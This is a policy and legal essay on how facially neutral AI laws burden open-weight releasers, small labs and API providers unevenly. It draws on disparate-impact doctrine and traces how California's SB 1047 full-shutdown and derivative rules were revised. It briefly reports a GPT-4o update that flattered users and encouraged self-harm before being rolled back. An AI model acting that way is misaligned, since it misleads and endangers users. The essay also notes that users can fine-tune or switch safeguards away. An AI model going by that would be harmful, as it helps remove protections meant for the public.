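# AI rules that are neutral on paper and uneven in effect: open-weight releasers, small labs and API providers

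## How models are released and what each kind of developer still controls

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly place duties on developers, the companies and groups that train AI models, and mostly word each duty the same way for every developer they cover. A rule whose text treats everyone under it alike is called facially neutral, but its effects can still differ greatly. Lawyers speak of disparate impact when a neutral rule burdens one group markedly more than others, whether or not anyone intended the difference. California, New York, Illinois, the US federal government and the European Union have all passed or considered AI rules that raise this problem. How much such a rule burdens a developer depends mostly on how it releases its models and how much money and staff it has.

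### Weights, APIs and the range between closed and open

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes them as the mathematical parameters a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. Training, the expensive part, sets these numbers. Running the model afterwards means doing arithmetic with them, so anyone who has a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without asking its developer.

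Anyone who has the file can also change it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, so that it drafts contracts better, handles a minority language, or stops refusing dangerous requests. Quantisation stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines. Changed versions and unchanged copies are both derivatives.

Many developers keep a model's weights on computers they control and offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests over the network and receive answers. The customer can use the model but doesn't get a copy of the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer instead puts the weights on a public site for download.

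The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks the ways of releasing a model from fully closed to fully open. The most closed models can't be used by anyone outside the company. Next come models available only through a single app, such as the image generator Midjourney, then models that outside software can reach through an API, then API models that customers can fine-tune without receiving the weights. The more open releases let people download the weights, first alone, then with training data and code under some limits on use, and finally with everything public and no limits. Only this last step matches what programmers usually mean by "open source". Meta's Llama models, for instance, have downloadable weights but come with a restrictive licence and without the training code.

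Some releases do not fit on one step. The developers of Apertus, whose technical report is *Apertus 1.5* (2026), publish weights, code and the identity of every training dataset under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the material. They also require users to agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading and record each agreement, but they have no control over the file afterwards.

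For legal duties, the most important point on this scale is where the weights leave the developer's machines. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) admit that dividing models simply into open and closed is reductive, but they use the division because many of the disputed risks arise once a developer gives up exclusive control. A company can also publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take back weights that others have downloaded.

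### Three kinds of developer

An **API provider** keeps the weights, and every request passes through its computers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what this allows the provider to do: monitor use, limit how fast a customer sends requests, cut a customer off, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Providers use these powers on a large scale. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators look into suspicious activity, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and close the accounts involved. Such a company already does much of what a legal duty to act against misuse would require.

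A provider can also reverse a faulty update. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version.

An API provider's control has limits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers still have only a limited view of what customers finally do with the answers. Where a provider lets customers fine-tune through the API, some can train the safeguards away, much as they could with a downloaded file.

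An **open-weight releaser** publishes the weights and loses most of these powers over each downloaded copy. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare that release with the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o, but they note that it had no way to reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

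Monitoring also fails because a downloaded model may run on the user's own machine, on rented general-purpose cloud computers, or on a service that specialises in running models for others, and by default, as Kapoor and colleagues note, the developer sees none of this use. It can see roughly what a download page displays. The page for *Trinity-Large-Preview*, from Arcee AI, a San Francisco lab that publishes its weights, shows the previous month's downloads and a tree of known derivatives, but not what anyone did with the model. A releaser can ship filters that block harmful requests, but users can switch them off. It can also publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one.

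Derivatives of a released model soon become too numerous to track. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, and built family trees from the parent models that uploaders declared. One model from IBM, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 of them came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 descended from two of those 18. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on the platform went to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original. These counts are minimums in one respect, because they omit copies kept on private disks.

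Before publication, a releaser can test the model, remove dangerous material from the training data, and write the licence. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends offering access through an API first and publishing the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient time. After publication, the releaser's main remaining control is the licence, which is weak. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that 21.2% had documentation that referred to an acceptable-use policy. Permissive licences, which leave little room for limits on use, covered 61.4%. Even a binding policy helps only if the releaser learns of a breach, and releasers often have no practical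 way to do so.

People on different sides of the argument over open models agree on these losses of control. *MAIAM* opposes publishing the weights of the most capable models. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights. Their framework says much the same as *MAIAM* about monitoring and recall but differs on what should follow, which depends partly on how much risk published weights add.

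A **small lab** differs from the other two kinds of developer in its resources, however it releases its models. Arcee had about 30 staff when it released its largest model, Trinity Large. According to VentureBeat, the lab had raised just under $50 million in total and spent $20 million of it on a single 33-day training run. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, reports the company's own account that about $20 million paid for its whole 2025 range of models, including salaries. The two accounts disagree about what the money bought, but in both the lab spent a large share of its funds. A company in that position has to pay lawyers and auditors out of the money it needs for its next model.

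Small labs can grow. In September 2026 Arcee raised more money, at least $150 million according to one source, at a valuation above $1 billion. But Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight labs report trouble raising capital because investors doubt the economics of a product whose central part is free.

| After release, can it... | API provider | Open-weight releaser | Small lab |
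|---|---|---|---|
| see how people use the model? | Yes, on its own service | Hardly: download counts and declared derivatives | Only on its own API, with few staff to look |
| block a user? | Yes | No, once the user has a copy | Only on its own API |
| patch a flaw? | Yes, for all users at once | It can offer a new version, which users may ignore | As its form of release allows, with few engineers |
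| withdraw the model? | Yes | It can stop its own downloads; copies remain | As its form of release allows |
| trace copies? | Normally there are none outside | Rarely | Rarely, if it has published weights |
| pay for lawyers and auditors? | Depends on its income | Depends on its income | With difficulty |

The types overlap. OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia are large companies that publish the weights of some models. OpenAI is an API provider for its main products and an open-weight releaser for gpt-oss. A small lab that sells access through an API and publishes no weights has the full set of controls but little money to operate them. Even a single model can fall under two headings. Arcee publishes the weights of Trinity Large, and customers can also buy the model's output through an API at $0.90 per million tokens (words or parts of words). The API's operator can close a customer's account,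 but the customer can still download the weights.

### Hosts and downstream developers

Two other groups hold some of the control that a releaser has given up. Model hosts are companies that store model files or run models for paying customers. Hugging Face and Civitai store files, while Clarifai runs models. In December 2025, Clarifai (2025) announced that it was serving two of Arcee's smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, through an API. However, Arcee's download page for the preview version of Nano described an experimental model that ["will not be hosted anywhere"]().

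On its *Trinity Nano Preview* page, Arcee AI invited people to download the model and try it. Once a model's weights are public, any company with suitable hardware can offer it as a service.

Hosts that run models know which models their customers are using, so a releaser could arrange some monitoring with them, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest. Hosts that store files can remove them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) notes that Hugging Face has a content policy and a channel for reporting models, though its enforcement appears to be reactive. Civitai said that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material, and that it removed roughly five to ten models a month. Removal deters casual users, but a determined user can look for a copy elsewhere.

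Downstream developers, who modify a model or build on it, decide what their own versions do. They can remove a safeguard or add a better one, and the original developer may never learn of the change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it remains unclear who should be held responsible for a harmful modification.

### How equal text becomes unequal burden

*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) argues that policy proposals too often assume a single company that develops a product, controls its distribution and governs what happens afterwards. Where that assumption fails, or where the company is very small, the same rule can impose quite different burdens.

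**A rule can require control that a developer no longer has.** If a rule required every publisher to correct a false statement in all copies of a text within a day, a news website could comply by editing the page. A publisher that had sold ten thousand paperbacks could not comply, however much it spent, because the books would be in other people's houses. Developers that publish model weights have the same problem, and even a company as wealthy as OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss-120b.

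**A duty with a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's.** If every business that serves food had to buy a yearly inspection for $10,000, a hotel with sales of $10 million would spend 0.1% of them on it, and a café with sales of $100,000 would spend 10%. Staff time works the same way. One full-time compliance officer would be a thirtieth of the staff at a lab with 30 employees, but less than a thousandth at a company with thousands. The form of release makes no difference, so a small API provider bears as much of a burden as a small open-weight lab.

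**The duty makes a developer responsible for what strangers do.** If car suppliers had to pay for the damage drivers cause, a rental firm could check licences, take deposits, turn away bad customers and get the car back. A dealer that sold the car years ago could do none of this, and the present owner might have altered the brakes. The dealer could still obey the rule, since paying compensation requires no control over the car, but it could not foresee or limit the bill, which would grow with every car it sold. An open-weight releaser faces a similar bill for derivatives, and is responsible for more strangers if its model is popular.

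Under a single law, a small lab that publishes weights may be unable to afford a required inspection, recall downloaded copies of its model, or turn away users. A large company that publishes weights can afford the inspection but still cannot recall the copies, so an exemption for small businesses would not help it. A small lab that sells only API access can correct its model and turn away customers, so the exemption might be all the relief it needs.

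## How to tell whether an even-handed rule is unfairly uneven

If a rule costs some companies more than others, its fairness depends on what the extra burden achieves and whether another rule could achieve as much with less of it. A ban on lead in paint costs manufacturers who use lead the most, but few people would soften it for their sake. American employment law has a well-developed way of judging this, which began with a dispute at a power station.

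### Griggs v. Duke Power

The facts come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Until 1965 the Duke Power Company openly kept Black employees at its Dan River plant in North Carolina in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid in the other operating departments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, took effect in July 1965. The company dropped its restriction that year but required a high-school diploma to transfer out of the Labor Department. New employees who wanted to work in any other department also had to pass two aptitude tests. A few months later the company let existing staff without a diploma transfer if they passed tests of general intelligence and mechanical understanding. It set the pass marks near the national median for high-school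 graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

Thirteen of the plant's 14 Black employees sued over these conditions, which applied to workers of every race. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, but only 12% of Black men had. In a separate case, federal officials had found that 58% of white candidates passed a set of tests that included the plant's two, compared with 6% of Black candidates. The Court traced the gap to the inferior education that Black people had received in segregated schools.

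The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, and the company even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The appeals court treated the lack of intent as decisive, but the Supreme Court reversed it without a dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, not simply at motives. An employer therefore had to show that a requirement with a discriminatory effect was related to the job. Duke Power couldn't. A vice-president testified that the company expected the requirements to improve its workforce in general, but nobody had properly studied whether they did. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule were doing the work well and winning promotion.

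Burger compared the company's offer to the fable of the fox and the stork, in which a host serves food in a dish that doesn't fit the guest's mouth. He accepted that employers could still set demanding tests, as long as the tests measured "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

### The three steps

*Griggs* supplied two questions: does the practice fall harder on one group, and does the job require it? In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) the Court added another. Even if a test was related to the job, employees could win by pointing to a different test that would serve the employer without a similar racial effect. Congress wrote the whole sequence into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, sets it out:

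1. **Effect.** The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. **Justification.** The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. **Alternative.** The person complaining shows that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The word "particular" comes from a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. Most of the cannery workers were nonwhite, while most of the company's other employees were white. The Supreme Court held that the workers could not rely on these percentages without identifying the hiring practice that produced them. It also required the workers to persuade the court that the practice was unjustified. In 1991, Congress shifted that burden to the employer but kept the requirement to identify a practice.

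Both points apply to AI. Someone who says that a law "hurts open source" has to identify the wording that causes the harm. And when nobody has good evidence about a risk, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose.

### Intent, and the state of the law now

The US Constitution gives less protection than Title VII, which is a statute. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court considered a written test for police recruits in Washington, DC, which Black applicants failed more often than white applicants. It held that a neutral law does not violate the Constitution's equal protection guarantee merely because it affects one race more than another. A challenger has to show that the law has a discriminatory purpose. Uneven effects can be evidence of that purpose, but they are not enough on their own unless a statute makes them unlawful.

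The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the statutes on this basis. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025). The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) lists five departments that removed disparate-impact provisions from their rules for federally funded programmes between December 2025 and July 2026. ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) that the Education Department did the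 same.

In an opinion issued in June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and read each of the three steps in the employer's favour. On its reading, the complainant must first show that the practice, and not some outside factor, caused the gap. The employer then need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Finally, the complainant must produce specific evidence that an equally effective alternative exists. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

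The three steps still apply despite this. The opinion is neither a statute nor a court ruling, as the National Law Review article points out. Employees can still sue under Title VII, and state agencies can still enforce their own laws.

### Other tests that look behind neutral wording

**Interstate commerce.** The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not unduly burden that trade. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state. The company already had a packing plant across the border in California, and building one in Arizona would have cost about $200,000. The Supreme Court struck the order down and held that a neutral state law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Judges also consider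 whether the state could have served its purpose with less effect on trade. Courts therefore examine effect, justification and alternatives, much as they do under Title VII.

The Court has since made the test harder to use. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains how pork producers lost *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of whole pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement. California imports most of its pork, so out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six thought courts could still use *Pike* balancing on neutral laws. But no majority held both views, so the producers lost. Justice Neil Gorsuch, with two colleagues, argued that a court has no way to weigh farmers'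 costs against Californians' moral and health interests. A judge would face the same difficulty in weighing a lab's legal bills against a small reduction in the chance of a disaster.

The question may soon reach the courts. After an executive order in December 2025, the Justice Department announced a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds that none of the significant state AI laws it considers treats out-of-state firms differently, which leaves only the argument that the laws place an undue burden on interstate trade under the *Pike* test. Even a successful challenge would have little to do with how developers release their models, because *Pike* protects trade between states, and a California rule can burden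 an open-weight lab in San Francisco as much as one in Texas.

EU directives on discrimination define "indirect discrimination" as a neutral rule that puts people of, say, one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Court of Justice reasoned this way in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), about a German department store whose pension scheme excluded many part-time workers, who were mostly women. The store had to show that the exclusion met a real business need and was necessary to meet it. The necessity test includes checking for a less harmful alternative, which American law makes a separate step.

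Companies can challenge EU legislation under two broad principles, proportionality and equal treatment, although they cannot use indirect discrimination law to complain about how a rule affects their way of releasing software. Proportionality requires a measure to go no further than its aim requires and to be the least onerous of the measures that would work. Equal treatment forbids the legislature to treat like cases differently, or different cases alike, without an objective reason. An open-weight releaser could argue that a law wrongly treats it like an API provider when their situations differ. Its chances would be poor, because the EU Court of Justice gives the legislature wide discretion in complex economic matters. In a 2008 case, the steelmaker Arcelor complained that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel but not the chemical or aluminium industries. The Court agreed that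 the industries were comparable but upheld the scheme.

Under the US Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980, a federal agency that proposes a rule must normally publish an analysis of its effects on small businesses, non-profits and local governments. The agency must also discuss lighter alternatives, such as a later deadline, simpler paperwork or an exemption. It has to explain its choice, but it doesn't have to choose the lightest option. It can skip the analysis if it certifies that the rule will not have a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small entities. The Act does not bind Congress or the states, which write most of the American AI rules at issue. It also would not help a large company that publishes weights.

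### The Stanford brief

Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford University policy brief from December 2023. They warned that proposals which never mention open models could still have an "uneven distributive impact" on them, and discussed three kinds of rule in detail.

One example is liability for what users do with a model. The brief cites a proposal by the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that suggested holding developers liable in this way. Such liability could expose open developers to severe claims over versions that other people have modified, whereas some closed developers already promise to protect their customers against copyright claims.

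Another was a duty to make generated content traceable to its origin, for example through a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. At the time, text watermarks did not survive modifications such as fine-tuning, so open developers might find the duty technically impossible to meet.

The brief also discusses liability for training data. Some open developers publish their data along with their weights, which makes it easier for copyright holders to find their own work there and sue. The brief mentions the lawsuits against Stability AI, an image-model company, over its use of public datasets from the organisation LAION. A developer that trained on the same material without disclosing it would run less risk. The uneven burden here comes from disclosure rather than from control or money, and the brief suggests that requiring every developer to disclose its data might sometimes help.

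They also thought that licensing schemes would burden open developers disproportionately. They doubted that licences for models trained with a great deal of computing power would prevent the best-documented harms, which were sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. The image models that produce such images need far less computing power to train.

The brief's argument about control is convincing, and later counts of downloads and derivatives support it. But the brief gives no figures for what any of the rules would cost. Bommasani and colleagues also argued that several of the proposals would not meaningfully reduce risk, based on how little evidence of extra risk there was in 2023. Models have become far more capable since, so that part of the argument needs new evidence. They advised legislators only to consult open developers before adopting such rules.

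### The argument, premise by premise

Put in full, the complaint against a neutral AI rule runs like this:

1. The rule treats every developer it covers alike.
2. To comply, a developer needs something that some developers lack, such as control over copies, money, or knowledge of what users do.
3. Those developers therefore bear a much heavier burden. They must spend more of their income, change how they release models, or stop.
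4. The extra burden brings no matching gain in safety, or a different rule would bring the same gain with less of it.
5. Legislators should not impose burdens that they could avoid at no cost to safety.
6. So they should change the rule.

Anyone can check premise 1 by reading the law, and premises 2 and 3 by looking at how developers work. Hardly anybody rejects premise 5. Most of the disagreement is about premise 4.

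People who want strict rules for open weights can accept that such rules are uneven in effect and still think them fair. In their view, a developer that can't recall a dangerous model has trouble complying for the same reason its release was dangerous. A railway whose trains had no brakes could not obey a law requiring every train to be able to stop within a certain distance, but nobody would call the law biased against that railway. Duke Power's diploma rule was different because the company could not show that a diploma had anything to do with handling coal. Control over copies of a model clearly has something to do with stopping harm, though how much depends on what the model can do and what people could do without it.

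Weak evidence favours the side that doesn't bear the burden of proof, so it matters whether legislators must show that open release of a certain kind of model adds serious risk before they burden it, or releasers must show that it doesn't. Title VII puts the burden on the employer that wants to keep its practice, and the legislature is the analogous party here. But an employer that wrongly drops a test hires some worse workers, whereas a legislature that wrongly drops a safety rule may expose the public to irreversible harm. That is a reason to ask legislatures for less proof when the possible harm is very large.

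### Where the comparison with employment law breaks down

Title VII protects people from discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, so it does not cover open-weight releasers as a group. American courts uphold ordinary business regulation if they can find any rational basis for it, even when it hurts some firms much more than others. Open-weight releasers also have no history like the one in *Griggs*, where the Court worried that neutral tests would preserve the effects of past overt discrimination.

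Developers can also choose how to release their models. A lab can decide to sell access through an API, whereas a Black worker at Dan River could not change his race or go back and attend a better school. This weakens the complaint but doesn't defeat it, because a small lab can't choose to have a large income, and a developer that published its weights three years ago can't undo that now. And when a lab can comply only by giving up open release, the rule's effects include the loss of whatever benefit the release would have brought to the lab and to everyone who would have used the weights.

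Ben Brooks (2024) argued in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that neutral wording can restrict open models without attracting the scrutiny that an explicit restriction would. He was writing about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models. Brooks was then head of public policy at Stability AI, which published weights and had an interest in the outcome. Still, legislators should know before they vote whether a rule amounts to a ban on open release.

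The reasoning is easier to apply to AI than to employment in one respect, because a legislature may openly sort businesses by size or method of release. The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection to disparate-impact liability is that it pushes employers to make decisions by race to even out their numbers. The Office cites New Haven, Connecticut, which refused to use the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. A legislature that writes one duty for companies that host their models and another for companies that publish them doesn't raise this problem.

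So the three steps rarely give a developer a case to bring to court. They are more useful to the people who draft and debate a law, who can use them to check it before it passes.

### One clause, three developers

Suppose a law includes this clause: "A developer must be able to disable every copy of its model within 24 hours." It applies to all models and is meant to stop any that turn out to be dangerous. An early draft of SB 1047 had a similar requirement.

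For an **API provider**, the effect is small. The copies run on computers it owns or rents, and it probably already has engineers on call. If a cloud company runs some copies for it, their contract needs a paragraph about shutdown. The justification is strong, since switching off the servers ends everybody's access at once. The provider's only serious complaint is that "every copy" includes any stolen ones, which it can't disable. An exception for theft would remove a duty nobody could meet, with little loss of safety, provided the law deals with security elsewhere.

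Once somebody has downloaded the file, an open-weight releaser cannot comply, even with a longer deadline, because the rule requires it to disable "every copy" of the model. If "every copy" includes derivatives, the developer would also have to disable models it has never heard of.

Whether the clause is justified depends on when the developer published the model. If the model is already public, the clause is unjustified, because the developer would be in breach from the day the law took effect, with no way to comply, and nobody would be any safer. For future models, the only sure way to comply is not to publish, so the clause is in effect a ban on open weights and has to be justified as one. A ban would be very hard to justify for a small model that transcribes speech. It would be easier to justify for a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, if closed models and existing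 tools would not give the same help. The answer also depends on how strict the standard is. The clause would easily pass the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, since an off switch is obviously helpful, but under the standard in *Griggs* its supporters would need evidence that the models it covers are dangerous enough to justify it.

Legislators could instead require the releaser to withdraw its own downloads and warn the companies that host copies. That would cost far less and stop many casual users, but private copies would keep running, so it would be as effective as the full duty only if determined users are not the main danger. A company could also escape the full duty by publishing its weights. Legislators who adopt the lighter duty for dangerous models need some other safeguard before release.

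A **small lab** that offers only an API can switch its model off as completely as a large provider can, but the deadline is harder for it to meet, because covering nights and weekends would take up a large share of its few engineers' time. The lab's size does not justify a slower shutdown, because a dangerous model does as much harm in a day whoever made it. If the clause allows it, the lab could meet the same deadline with much less of its engineers' time by arranging for its cloud company, which has staff on duty all night, to cut off the model on request.

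A small lab that publishes weights also has the releaser's problem. Exempting small companies would free it from a duty it can't meet. The exemption would do little harm in the case of the speech model, but the model that helps with viruses would remain just as dangerous.

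## The duty to shut a model down: California's SB 1047

The imaginary clause about disabling every copy of a model had a real counterpart in California. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes involving the largest AI models, and it would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) went through ten amended versions between March and August, and the meaning of "full shutdown" changed. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so no developer had to comply. Its drafts still show legislators rewriting a neutral duty after critics complained that open-weight releasers could not meet it.

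In its final form, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that much computing cost over $100 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power. A lab like Arcee, which spent $20 million on a training run, would have been far below the $100 million threshold. The main difference in the bill's effect was therefore between large companies that sell access to their best models and large companies, such as Meta, that publish the weights.

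The bill targeted "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

### The first definition

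Under the April 16 version of the bill, a developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown before it began training a model. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, and all its copies and derivatives, on all computers and storage devices "within custody, control, or possession of a person". A "person" was any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Somebody who had downloaded the weights to a laptop possessed a copy, so read literally, the bill required the developer to be able to stop that copy too, which no open-weight releaser could have done.

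The startup investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had campaigned against the bill. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the duty to shut a model down applied only to models within the developer's control, and that this had always been the intent.

The April text supports both readings of "a person". Its drafters could have written "the developer", as they did elsewhere in the bill when they referred to weights escaping "from the developer's custody", which suggests that "a person" meant anybody. But nearly every computer is in somebody's possession, so on that reading the phrase about custody and possession would exclude almost nothing, and courts try to avoid readings that make words redundant.

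The wording also has an innocent explanation, which is that the definition had to fit companies that operate large computing clusters as well as developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which analyses the March version, lists a separate full-shutdown duty for those companies. That makes Wiener's account plausible, but a company about to train a very expensive model would have been rash to rely on it, because California's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for a later one.

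The same committee analysis described the duty as a "kill switch". Opponents adopted the phrase, and Wiener later called it "evocative but misleading".

At that stage a developer was exempt from the duty if it could reasonably rule out that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. It had to allow for changes that other people might make after training, which would have made the exemption hard to claim for a very capable model. The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June, partly because developers had to judge a model before it existed.

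### Narrowing the duty to copies the developer controls

By June 5 the drafters had replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. They had also excluded models used under a licence that the licensor had not granted at its discretion and the parties had not negotiated separately. This seems to describe an open-weight licence, which anyone can accept by downloading the file. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was hard to interpret and too narrow.

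The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the shutdown duty had constantly worried the open-source community, and rewrote it. A full shutdown now meant stopping a covered model's training, the covered model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Because the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, copies that other people had downloaded fell outside the duty. The committee wrote that open-source users could "rest easy", since the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch. But the control limit applied only to derivatives and not to the words "a covered model", which left a little room to read the duty as still covering downloaded copies.

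The California Legislature closed that gap in the text it passed in August, where the phrase "controlled by a developer" applies to both the model and its derivatives. Supporters of the bill explained in their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* that a developer that has released the weights does not control other people's copies and has no duty to shut them down. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also described the duty as covering models that companies directly control.

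After these changes, the shutdown duty was lighter for a releaser than for an API provider. The API provider had to be able to stop practically every copy in use. It also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, for instance if a power company relied on the model. A releaser only had to be able to switch off its own servers, so anyone who had downloaded the model could keep using it. The bill let both decide when they would shut a model down, but they had to write down those conditions in advance.

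The amended duty let a company reduce its obligations by publishing its weights, as the lighter alternative to the imaginary clause would. To make up for this, the bill relied on its pre-release requirements for developers, which covered derivatives.

### Who answers for a modified model

The April version defined a derivative as any copy of a model, modified or not, or a combination of the model with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition, so a published model that somebody had retrained for months at great expense would still have been a derivative of the original. The original developer needed a safety protocol that gave reasonable assurance that it would neither produce a dangerous model nor enable anyone to produce a dangerous derivative, or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm from a dangerous model.

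The drafters then looked for a threshold at which responsibility should pass to whoever modified the model. By June 5 they had set it at 25% of the computing power used for the original training. The Assembly committee replaced this with a fixed line of 3 × 10^25 operations. That was just under 30% of the original training for the smallest covered model, which used just over 10^26 operations, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27.

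Either threshold left the original developer responsible for nearly every modification anyone was likely to make, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted whether a developer could guarantee safety across such a range. It cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training data. OpenAI advised that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of that figure. The committee kept the threshold but let a new state body adjust it from 2027.

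In August Wiener added a cost test. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three groups that sponsored the bill, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model would not count as a developer and would have no duties under the bill. Only a person's own fine-tuning counted towards the threshold, so nobody could reach it by downloading a model that others had modified at great expense. A person who passed both thresholds, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. From that point the fine-tuner was responsible for safety, according to *Setting the Record Straight*, the supporters' reply to Democrats in Congress.

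| Version (2024) | What a full shutdown had to stop | When responsibility passed to a fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Never |
| June 5 | Copies and derivatives held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exclusion for some licences | Above 25% of the original training compute |
| Committee amendments, June 18 | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives that a developer controls | At 3 × 10^25 operations |
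| As passed, August | Training, and models and derivatives that a developer controls | At 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, so at those prices the $10 million threshold would have made no difference. It would have offered protection later, as computing got cheaper or if a state agency lowered the compute threshold, which it could have done from 2027. No agency could have changed the $10 million figure.

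This rule would have protected downstream developers. A startup that adapted a published model for $50,000 would have needed no shutdown switch, safety protocol or auditor. The rule would not have protected the company that published the model, though, because a modification too cheap to make the startup a developer under the bill would have left responsibility with the publisher.

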